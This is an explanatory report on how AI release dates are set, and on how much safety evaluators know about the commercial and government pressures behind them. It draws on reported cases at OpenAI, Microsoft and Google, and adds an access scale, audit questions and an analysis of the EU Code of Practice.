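# What AI safety teams are told about the commercial reasons for release dates

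## How a release date is set and who reviews the model

After training a new model, an AI company tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, decides what protections it needs, and sets a release date. The people who test the model may not be the ones who set the date. The testers may know the date and the reasons for it, only the date, or neither.

In this report, safety staff are the people at an AI company who test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or who advise on or decide whether it is safe to release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it will do when someone works around its safeguards. The release review is the step at which a company uses the safety evidence to decide whether it may release the model. A commercial reason is any business, partner, competitive or financial consideration that sets or changes the release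 date.

What safety staff know about the commercial reasons for a release date matters to anyone who must later judge whether the release was sound. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The allegation concerns a culture rather than any one release, so a court or an auditor testing it against a particular launch would want to know what the safety staff knew about the schedule at the time. This knowledge also matters inside a company, where a safety lead who asks for two more weeks of testing may or may not know what the delay would cost.

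A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and the conditions that must be met before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It requires stronger protections once a model's ability in one of these areas crosses a "High" or "Critical" threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories whose models pose systemic risk commit to writing a safety framework, releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and submitting a report on the model before release.

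### From the end of training to release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure in terms borrowed from older safety-critical industries. The developer compares the risk it has measured with criteria it set beforehand and releases the product if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it adds protections, measures the risk again and repeats the comparison. AI companies apply this procedure unevenly. Some stop a release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while OpenAI and Anthropic use thresholds more as a series of steps, each requiring further safeguards.

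OpenAI has described its release process in some detail, so it is the example used here, though the bodies and job titles will differ at other companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people outside the company, and the release date usually means the start of this stage. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, so employees may have been using it for some time before the launch. Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on external release.

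OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not assign anyone to propose a release date. In most software businesses a product or commercial team proposes it. The same is probably true of AI companies, but this is an inference from ordinary practice and is not documented for OpenAI.

The evaluators' part is much better documented. Before deployment, every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. The evaluators use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. If OpenAI wants more evidence, slower work can follow, such as attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside firms. OpenAI treats even thorough testing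 as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Who these evaluators are has been disputed since the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relied on that report, includes an on-the-record denial from a company spokesperson. Neither side disputes that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI says that all of them report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anyone tracing who knew what about a launch would therefore need to ask several groups, since one may have heard about the schedule when another had not.

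The test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper investigation. If the model needs safeguards, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against it, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger protections or different release conditions. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Judging how disruptive a request would be takes some knowledge of the launch plan, which is one reason to ask what the group is told about it.

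The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final go/no-go decision. The framework calls this person OpenAI Leadership. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, accepts or rejects their recommendations, and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation. A chief executive who makes the final decision is technically one of the safety staff as defined above, but the problem of access concerns the people who test and advise, because whoever makes that decision can ask for the commercial facts.

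The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft, was also meant to approve releases of OpenAI models.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements. Under the framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If the risks exceed the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further protections have reduced them to that level.

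An evaluation can add work late in the process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, describes a recent case. The company had already said that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and after more tests it concluded that the model did. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation led to stronger safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, so the rules may also change.

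### Commercial reasons for a date

Six kinds of reason cover most of what can fix a date from outside the safety review. The examples are invented.

- Partner commitment, a promise to another organisation to deliver a model or feature by a date or on stated terms: a carmaker's contract puts the model in the dashboard of a car that goes on sale in June.
- Launch event: the company has booked a hall for its developer conference, and the model is the main announcement.
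- A rival's release: a competitor has announced a model for Thursday, and the executives want theirs out on Wednesday.
- Fundraising or a share listing: investors will agree a price in October, and management wants usage figures from the new model by then.
- Computing cost: the company starts paying for the chips that will serve the model on 1 April, whether or not customers are using it.
- Government request: a defence ministry wants the model in time for an exercise in September.

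A government request is only loosely commercial, but it belongs on the list because it can move a release date for reasons outside the safety evidence, and because the government may also be a customer. Several reasons can apply to one launch, and any of them can delay it or bring it forward. For example, a company short of chips may wait until it has enough to meet demand.

TNW reported that by August 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion and the company was heading for a share listing. OpenAI therefore had financial interests in its release timetable, but these figures do not show that those interests fixed the date of any model.

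A rival's release is a special case because it can also be evidence in the safety review. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own required safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Safety staff may therefore hear a lot about how a competitor's model affects risk without hearing anything about how it affects their own company's launch date.

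### The date, the reason and the room to move

A "hard deadline" combines three facts that people in companies speak of as one: the date, the company's reason for choosing it, and how far it can shift, including the consequences of each shift.

An evaluator can know a release date and the reason for it without knowing how easily it can be moved. Two models may both be due on 1 June because of a promise to a partner, yet one contract imposes a heavy penalty from the first day of delay, while the other partner would accept a month's wait. A date can also be hard to move simply because the chief executive has announced it on television. An evaluator told only that a date is "for a partner" still has to guess how far it can move.

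There is little public evidence of what a company loses through delay, and the clearest examples concern training rather than release. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that, according to the company, this involved substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays to research, and monitoring that added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI later said that a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had also hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws partly on TechCrunch. Neither report gives a monetary figure for the delay,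 and both rely on OpenAI's own account of what it lost.

OpenAI says that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its newer requirements slow the pace of releases generally. So at least one company, by its own account, moves release dates for safety reasons, though how far a date can move depends on the launch.

### The access scale

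Readers can use the scale below, from 0 to 4, to compare what safety staff know at different launches. The scale is this reference's own and does not come from any law or company policy.

In an invented example, a company's head of sales promises a phone maker in February that a new model will run the assistant on a handset due in shops on 20 May. The phone maker will accept the older model for the first two weeks at no charge. After that it may withhold $30 million. Training ends on 1 April and the evaluators start work.

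| Level | What safety staff know | In the invented launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No firm date until late | The evaluators hear "some time this quarter" and learn of 20 May on 12 May |
| 1 | The date alone | In early April they learn that the model goes out on 20 May |
| 2 | The kind of reason | They also learn that a partner is waiting for it |
| 3 | The terms: what the company promised, to whom, and the cost of missing the date | They learn of the phone maker, the two free weeks and the $30 million |
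| 4 | Presence where the company sets the date | The safety lead is in the February meeting, before the company makes the promise |

In this launch, only staff at level 3 or above can see that the release date could move. Staff at level 2 could easily assume that 20 May is fixed and cut back their tests to fit, although the company could release two weeks later without paying anything. Level 4 differs from level 3 mainly in timing, because a safety lead who is present in February can ask for a later date or for a clause that makes delivery depend on the release review. Being present does not give the safety lead a veto, and a higher level means that staff know more, which does not necessarily make the arrangement better.

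People in the same company can be at different levels. Firms protect sensitive projects through compartmentalisation, which means staff see only the information their own project requires, and the few who may know more are formally "read in". OpenAI said in 2024 that it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation" as a security measure, but did not say whether this would cover launch plans. In the invented launch, the safety lead might be read in at level 3 while the evaluators who run the tests stay at level 1. Anyone applying the scale therefore has to record whose level it is and when that person reached it. For example, an evaluator who learns all the terms on 12 May is at level 3 with eight days left.

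## Finding out what safety staff are told

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from journalists, whose sources are mostly anonymous current or former employees. The reporters usually wanted to find out whether a company had rushed its testing, so they recorded how long the testers had and what the testers thought of it, but seldom what anyone had told the testers about the reason for the release date. The access levels below are therefore minimums, and staff may have known more.

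### Short testing at OpenAI

The fullest public account of the testers' side concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI's leaders chose the date, and the safety team knew it before the final model was ready to test. The team then fitted the evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some members of the team had felt pressure to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's sources said. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

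A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a more favourable account. He realised in April that time would be tight and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team rehearsed the tests, scheduled human evaluators in different cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

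None of that preparation would have been possible without a date, so even level 1 on the access scale has some practical value. But the fallback plan changed only which model would be released. Nobody quoted in the article mentioned the option of launching later or explained why the leaders wanted May. The testers were therefore at least at level 1. The representative may have known more, since he was negotiating with the chief technology officer, but this is unclear from the article.

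OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said on the record that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. The representative thought a week was enough for the tests, though he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The critics and the company disagree about whether the testing was adequate, but they agree on the facts that are useful for a question about access, which are that the testing took one week and that the team had seen the squeeze coming.

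Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling far more capable AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they did not yet know when future models would meet their safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They were speaking about releases in general, and it is not known whether anyone had told the GPT-4o testers the same thing in April.

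In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarised the story, which relied on eight people familiar with the matter and covered staff and outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change reckless.

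These summaries do not support any access level, because a three-day testing period can have different causes. The company may have announced the date at the last minute, which would be level 0, or the model may have arrived late for a date that everyone had known for months, which is closer to what happened with GPT-4o.

When asked about the Financial Times story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's new Preparedness Framework, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" inside OpenAI, and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised about safety or who was working on it. The employee did not mention promises to partners, but someone who could not follow the safety promises would probably have had trouble following those too.

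A later Financial Times investigation, from February 2026, often comes up in the same discussion but is less relevant. The Irish Times reprinted it as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to ChatGPT. One former employee thought that competition with Google and Anthropic left the company less able to slow down. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the general picture and said that long-term research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment. This dispute over budgets helps explain why OpenAI might want early release dates, but the article doesn't describe how anyone set a date or what safety staff were told.

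### When staff heard a reason

In a recorded meeting, a Microsoft executive gave ethics staff a commercial reason for speed. The company's ethics and society team helped product designers foresee harm and had been studying the risks of using OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. After a reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven people, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told them that the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get those models to customers quickly was "very very high".

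Fortune (2023) placed the remarks in late 2022. The meeting is sometimes misdated to March 2023, when the remarks appeared in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

One employee on the call accepted that there were "business issues at play" and asked Montgomery to reconsider the cuts. He refused, saying "You don't have the view that I have" and adding that they could probably be glad of it. The team knew what kind of reason was behind the cuts and which executives it came from, and Montgomery told them there was more he was not sharing. The published extracts mention no release date. This case does not fit the access scale neatly, because staff had the reason (level 2) without the date (level 1).

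An audio recording is better evidence than an anonymous recollection, but outsiders have only the passages that Platformer chose. Microsoft defended its overall investment in responsible AI in a statement, but the published part does not address what Montgomery said about pressure. Some of what the executives could see soon became public. When Microsoft relaunched Bing with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of market share taken from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

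Google's staff heard something similar before the launch of Bard, its first public chatbot, in March 2023. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal, is based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's leaders declared a competitive "code red" in December 2022. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. She suggested that faster releases might require compromises, and that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness, though a product would still need a perfect score on child safety.

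The reviewers thus heard the reason for the hurry along with a suggestion to lower a standard. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it, so many people knew a launch was coming. The account supports the reason at level 2 but does not establish when the reviewers learned the actual date.

Accounts differ on what happened to the reviewers' assessment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai had overruled an evaluation in which members of her team found Bard unready. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added risks to the reviewers' list and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra protections. If she is right, the reviewers identified risks and other people decided whether to launch despite them.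 Bloomberg also found employees who thought Google had checked Bard sufficiently, and the company said that responsible AI remained a top priority. But staff said the teams building AI features were siloed, which made it hard for ordinary employees to see what the company as a whole was doing.

OpenAI had its own code red three years later, and the reason for GPT-5.2's release date is disputed. On 1 December 2025, Altman sent employees a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had recently released Gemini 3. According to Sun (2025), The Verge reported by the end of that week, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2's release from later in December to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th.

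Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, denied the connection. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also reported that, according to OpenAI, selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean that it existed before the memo. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in response to Google, but weaker evidence about the release date, because a company can finish a model in November and still decide in December to release it a week or two early. Simo added that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols.

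Some OpenAI workers apparently wanted a later release to give them time to improve the model, according to International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, but nothing identifies them as safety staff. An evaluator at OpenAI that week could have read the memo and the press reports and inferred a plausible reason for the date, which the company then denied, without having been told the reason. The public accounts therefore don't establish what access level safety staff had.

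### Requests from a government

The clearest case of staff learning why a release would happen in a particular way is GPT-5.6, in June 2026. Altman told employees in a question-and-answer session on 24 June that the model would go first to a small group of partners. He said the US government had asked for this and that it was the best route to a wide release as soon as possible, according to the technology news site The Information, which cited people familiar with the matter. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would approve access customer by customer and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

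Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that employees also learned that the preview would cover 20 partners and that Amazon's Bedrock platform would be one way to access the model. The request to limit the release came from the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI said publicly that Friday that customers would need government clearance, according to Fortune (2026), so the main fact does not depend on anonymous sources.

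This puts OpenAI's staff at level 2 and part of the way to level 3. They knew who had made the request, what it involved and roughly how long it might last. The accounts do not show whether they knew what would happen if OpenAI refused, and people outside the company disagreed about that. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the restrictions ended in July, a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying OpenAI did not need permission. But in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. A safety lead judging how freely OpenAI could set its timetable would therefore have had reason to take the request seriously, whatever its legal force.

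Altman spoke to staff two days before the public announcement, so most of them got late notice. Safety staff may have heard earlier, since the request concerned security testing, but there is no report that they did. OpenAI was also unusually free to explain itself, because it had not wanted a staggered release and could attribute the decision to someone else. A company that has promised a model to a customer by a certain day has more to hide, so OpenAI's openness about GPT-5.6 is probably a poor guide to how open companies are about commitments to partners.

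A government contract could fix a release date like any other partner commitment, but parts of it might be secret. No established account appears to link such a contract to a particular model's release date, or to report what safety staff knew of its terms.

### The missing terms

In most of these cases staff knew that a launch was coming, and in the GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 cases they knew roughly when. But nobody has reported that an evaluator knew what a company had promised a commercial partner, or what a delay would cost.

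| Case | Date | Reason | Terms | Access level shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Testers knew it | Unknown | Unknown | At least 1 |
| OpenAI's shorter testing, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Unknown | Staff heard of pressure from senior executives | An executive said staff lacked his view | Reason only |
| Bard, 2023 | Staff knew a launch was coming | Reviewers heard that Google wanted faster releases | Unknown | Reason only |
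| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Unknown for safety staff | In dispute | Unknown | None |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Staff heard a rough timetable | Altman told them | Some | 2, and part of 3 |

The blanks do not prove that companies kept the terms from their safety staff. An employee who knew the terms of a partner's contract would risk more by describing them to a reporter than by complaining about a short week of testing. Reporters also may not have asked about the terms.

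Most of the cases also come from OpenAI, which has attracted more of this kind of reporting than its rivals. That does not mean it tells its staff less. The Google case predates the current generation of models, and evidence about Anthropic, Meta and xAI is thin. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) described senior people leaving Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI in a single week of February 2026, several of them over ethical concerns. They included Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Even a sincere and well-informed resignation over a company's direction may not show whether the person knew why a model was due in a given month.

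Staff may now be less willing to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, while the researchers called the dismissals a pretext for punishing people who spoke out or worked with outside groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The dismissals do not seem to have been related to release dates.

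The episode still matters to anyone collecting evidence about access. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and could not tell what was allowed. OpenAI replied, in a statement that ETV Bharat published in *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Outsiders cannot check either account without the investigation's findings. But a partner's contract is plainly sensitive, and an employee unsure of the rules has good reason not to discuss one, even with an auditor.

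David Robinson, a recent critic who gave his name, resigned from OpenAI after the firings. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's published criticism concerns the pace and the culture. Because he worked on so many launches, he could probably say when he learned each release date and what reason he was given, but nobody seems to have asked him publicly.

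Apparently no one has published a survey of what safety staff know about release dates, either. Three people spoke to the press about GPT-4o, eight about shorter testing and 18 about Google. These numbers can't show what share of evaluators work at level 1 or at level 3, because reporters talk to whoever is willing, and people with a grievance are often more willing than others.

### Questions for an auditor

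An auditor can fill some of these gaps by interviewing staff. The questions should be about one past launch, since a general question about whether staff feel informed will produce a general answer. The auditor should first get the company's written confirmation that staff may discuss commercial information in the interviews, and should then interview each person alone. At OpenAI, the interviews should include each of the separately led risk teams.

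Someone on the commercial side should answer question 4 before the safety staff do. If an evaluator then says that no partner was waiting for the model, the auditor can check whether that is correct or the evaluator had never heard of the partner.

1. When did you first learn the planned release date, and which message or calendar entry shows it? A person who had no firm date until testing was nearly over was at level 0. A person who had it earlier was at level 1 or above.
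2. Did the date move after that? If so, who told you, and how soon after the decision?
3. What did you understand the reason to be at the time, and how did you know? Level 2 requires that someone with knowledge of the decision told you. A guess based on press reports does not count.
4. What had the company promised, to whom, and what would a delay of one week or one month have cost? Someone who could have answered this during the testing was at level 3.
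5. Did you, or someone representing safety staff, take part in the discussion that set the date, before the company made any promise? If so, that person was at level 4.
6. Did you ask for more time, or want to and decide against it? What did you believe would happen if you asked?
7. Did anyone refuse to tell you something about the launch, or tell you only after you had joined a restricted group?
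8. Who on the safety side knew more than you did, and could that person use the information without passing it on?

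## Deciding which commercial facts a safety assessment needs

Some commercial facts affect what a model could do to people after its release, while others only explain why the company is in a hurry. A safety team can tell them apart by imagining a change to the fact, with the release date fixed, and checking whether the evaluators would need different tests. In the invented phone launch, cutting the late penalty from $30 million to $3 million would not change the tests. But if the phone maker wanted the assistant to make payments as well as answer questions, the evaluators would have to test whether a stranger's text message could trick it into sending someone the owner's money.

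The commercial facts that change the risk are mostly about how the system will be used: who the partner is, where the system will run, which tools it can access, how many people will have it, and whether the company can withdraw it. A rival's launch, a revenue target, a penalty clause or a booked conference hall explains the pressure to release by a certain date. That pressure doesn't change what the model can do, but safety staff may still want to know about it because it affects how much testing they can do.

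An auditor should record an evaluator's access level separately from whether the evaluator has the facts about use, because the access scale does not measure the latter. An evaluator at level 1 could have everything the assessment needs if the company described the handset, its payment tool and its expected 40 million owners but withheld the partner's name and the penalty. An evaluator who knows the partner, the delivery terms and the penalty is at level 3, but may never have seen the list of tools.

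The EU's Code of Practice supports most of this sorting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists possible sources of "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Besides a model's abilities, the list covers its tools, its release strategy, the degree of human oversight, and the numbers of business users and end users. Under the Code, an assessment should also consider the other software that will include the model and the computing power it will have in use, as far as the company can reasonably foresee them. The Code does not explicitly list a partner's identity or the terms of a contract, so some rows of this table are interpretation.

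| Commercial fact | Part of the assessment it alters | Related part of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who the partner is | Who might misuse the model, and with what skill | Appendix 3.2 |
| Where the system runs | Who could reach the users' data or copy the model, and what security it needs | Appendices 1.3.3 and 4.2 |
| Which tools it can use | How evaluators set up the tests | Appendices 1.3.3 and 3.2 |
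| How closely people will supervise it | How far a mistake could go before anyone stopped it | Appendix 1.3.3 |
| How many people will have it | The estimated scale of harm | Appendix 1.3.3 and Measure 3.4 |
| Whether the company can withdraw it | Which protections must be ready before release | Measures 4.2 and 5.1 |
| A rival's launch | None, though the rival's model may be useful evidence | Measure 3.1 |
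| A revenue target | None, unless it implies a number of users | None |
| The penalty for delay | None | None |

Safety staff could easily miss the facts about withdrawal, because those facts may be in a contract that only lawyers read. Measure 4.2 lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model among the steps a company takes if the risks are not acceptable. Promising a partner twelve months of uninterrupted service would make those steps expensive, and if the partner runs the model on its own machines, the company may be unable to switch it off. Evaluators who don't know this may approve a model assuming that the company can correct any problem later.

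A revenue target can also contain a fact relevant to safety. If the target assumes 50 million users within three months, the assessment needs the number of users but not the revenue. Similarly, evaluators often need to know only what kind of organisation the partner is. Knowing that it is a retail bank, for example, gives them most of what they need for a test. The partner's name matters when the partner, or a government with power over it, might misuse the system.

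### Appendix 3.2 and Appendix 3.4

Appendix 3.2 of the Code (Samwald et al.) covers elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. It requires tests to use at least as much skill as people likely to misuse the model would. The tests must also match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. A company works out the expected use from the integrations (products and systems that include the model) "planned or considered" for the model itself, and from those already in use for similar models.

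The word "considered" includes unsigned deals. In the hypothetical launch, the company was considering the handset by February at the latest, so the tests that began in April should have included the handset's tools.

An integration used with similar models is covered only if it is "known to the Signatory" and the company cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. No knowledge condition applies to the company's own plans, presumably because a company knows what it is planning. But the signatory is the company as a whole, so it can know of a plan that its evaluators have never heard of. Appendix 3.2 does not make anyone responsible for passing the plan from the sales department to the people who run the tests, and if nobody tells them, their tests can match the plan only by chance.

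The half of the appendix about attackers is easier to follow without commercial information. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, records that evaluators adjusted how much computing power a model could use during cyberattack tests. Evaluators can make that adjustment without knowing anything about a partner.

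Appendix 3.4 lists what a company must give its evaluation teams. Point 2 covers information, and it includes the model's specifications, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. It does not mention partners, planned integrations or release dates. A company could therefore provide everything on the list without telling its evaluators about the product they are meant to test.

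The list is a minimum, though, because in the Code's glossary "including" introduces a non-exhaustive set and indicates further items. The information must also be appropriate for the risk and the method of testing. An evaluator can reasonably argue that point 2 covers a description of a planned integration, because a test meant to match that integration requires one. Outside evaluators who need access to commercially confidential information must agree to protect it, which also supports this argument, since the drafters evidently expected some evaluators to need that access.

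A company could reply that every item on the list is technical and that a contract is a different kind of document. That is a fair reason to withhold the contract, but a weak reason to withhold the contract's list of tools. Neither argument justifies giving an evaluator the revenue target or the penalty for delay, because a test can match the planned use without them.

### Google's Dragonfly project

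Google's Dragonfly project is a well-documented case, from outside frontier AI, of reviewers working without such facts. Dragonfly was the code name for a search engine that would have censored results in China, where Google had stopped running an earlier censored service in 2010. The fullest account is The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, published in November 2018. Yonatan Zunger, the engineer in charge of the privacy review, spoke on the record, and three other people who had worked on the project spoke anonymously. Google declined to answer questions for the article, and Scott Beaumont, its head of operations in China, did not respond to requests for comment.

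Zunger received the job in January 2017. At one of the first group meetings, that February, executives disclosed that the system would depend on a Chinese partner company with data centres probably in Beijing or Shanghai. This commercial arrangement changed the risk, because Chinese law requires companies to store Chinese users' data inside the country and to assist surveillance by the security agencies, as Amnesty International (2018) explained in an open letter to Google. Zunger, who attended some of the early meetings, warned executives that people might face interrogation or detention for looking up banned subjects.

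The six to eight privacy and security reviewers planned to check whether the system could withstand state and private hackers, whether users would control their own data, and whether users might accidentally reveal things about themselves. Zunger said that Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions," and wanted the review to be a formality. The three anonymous sources supported his account of Beaumont's attitude.

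The reviewers carried on and wrote a privacy report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that China's government would expect Google to be part of its policing and surveillance system. Google would find it difficult or impossible to fight government requests in court, to refuse to build surveillance systems, or even to tell users how others might use their data.

Google kept the teams on the project apart. Zunger said managers discouraged them from talking to each other, even about technical problems, except through Beaumont's staff. He called this highly unusual even for very confidential work. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the censorship plan, and managers told some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with anyone outside the project. Two sources said leaders often took no notes at high-level meetings.

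Zunger intended to present the report to Google's senior leaders, including Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. They postponed the meeting several times. When it took place, in late June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security reviewers, so they missed it. He believed this was deliberate. He had already decided to take a job elsewhere, and he does not know what happened to the report after he left.

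At this stage the reviewers knew the most important facts, and these were enough to identify many of the dangers that human rights groups raised publicly a year later. But the reviewers lost the chance to explain those dangers to the people making the decision.

The reviewers who later examined Dragonfly's code approved parts of it after hearing that it involved no user data, according to The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018). But the designers meant the system to link each person's searches to a phone number and to record the person's movements, device and clicks. When The Intercept exposed the project in August 2018, the reviewers examined the code again and felt that their colleagues had seriously and purposely misled them. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who had resigned over Dragonfly but had not worked on it, told senators that one reviewer described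 the review as "actively subverted".

Poulson also said he could directly verify that a prototype would let the Chinese partner look up a person's searches by phone number. The Intercept (2018) reported that an engineer's internal memo in September 2018 described the partner as having "unilateral access" to search histories, and that managers made employees delete the memo. The reviewers had known since 2017 that a partner existed, but none of these accounts shows when they learned how much the partner would be able to see.

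Google's engineers also kept the privacy team entirely unaware of one data source. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's leading search engine. Dragonfly engineers obtained large sets of those searches and used them to work out which sites China blocked, so that their own product could leave out thousands of those sites. Google normally had privacy staff review any such analysis, but they learned of this one only from The Intercept's reporting in August 2018, according to the publication's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*, which relied on anonymous sources.

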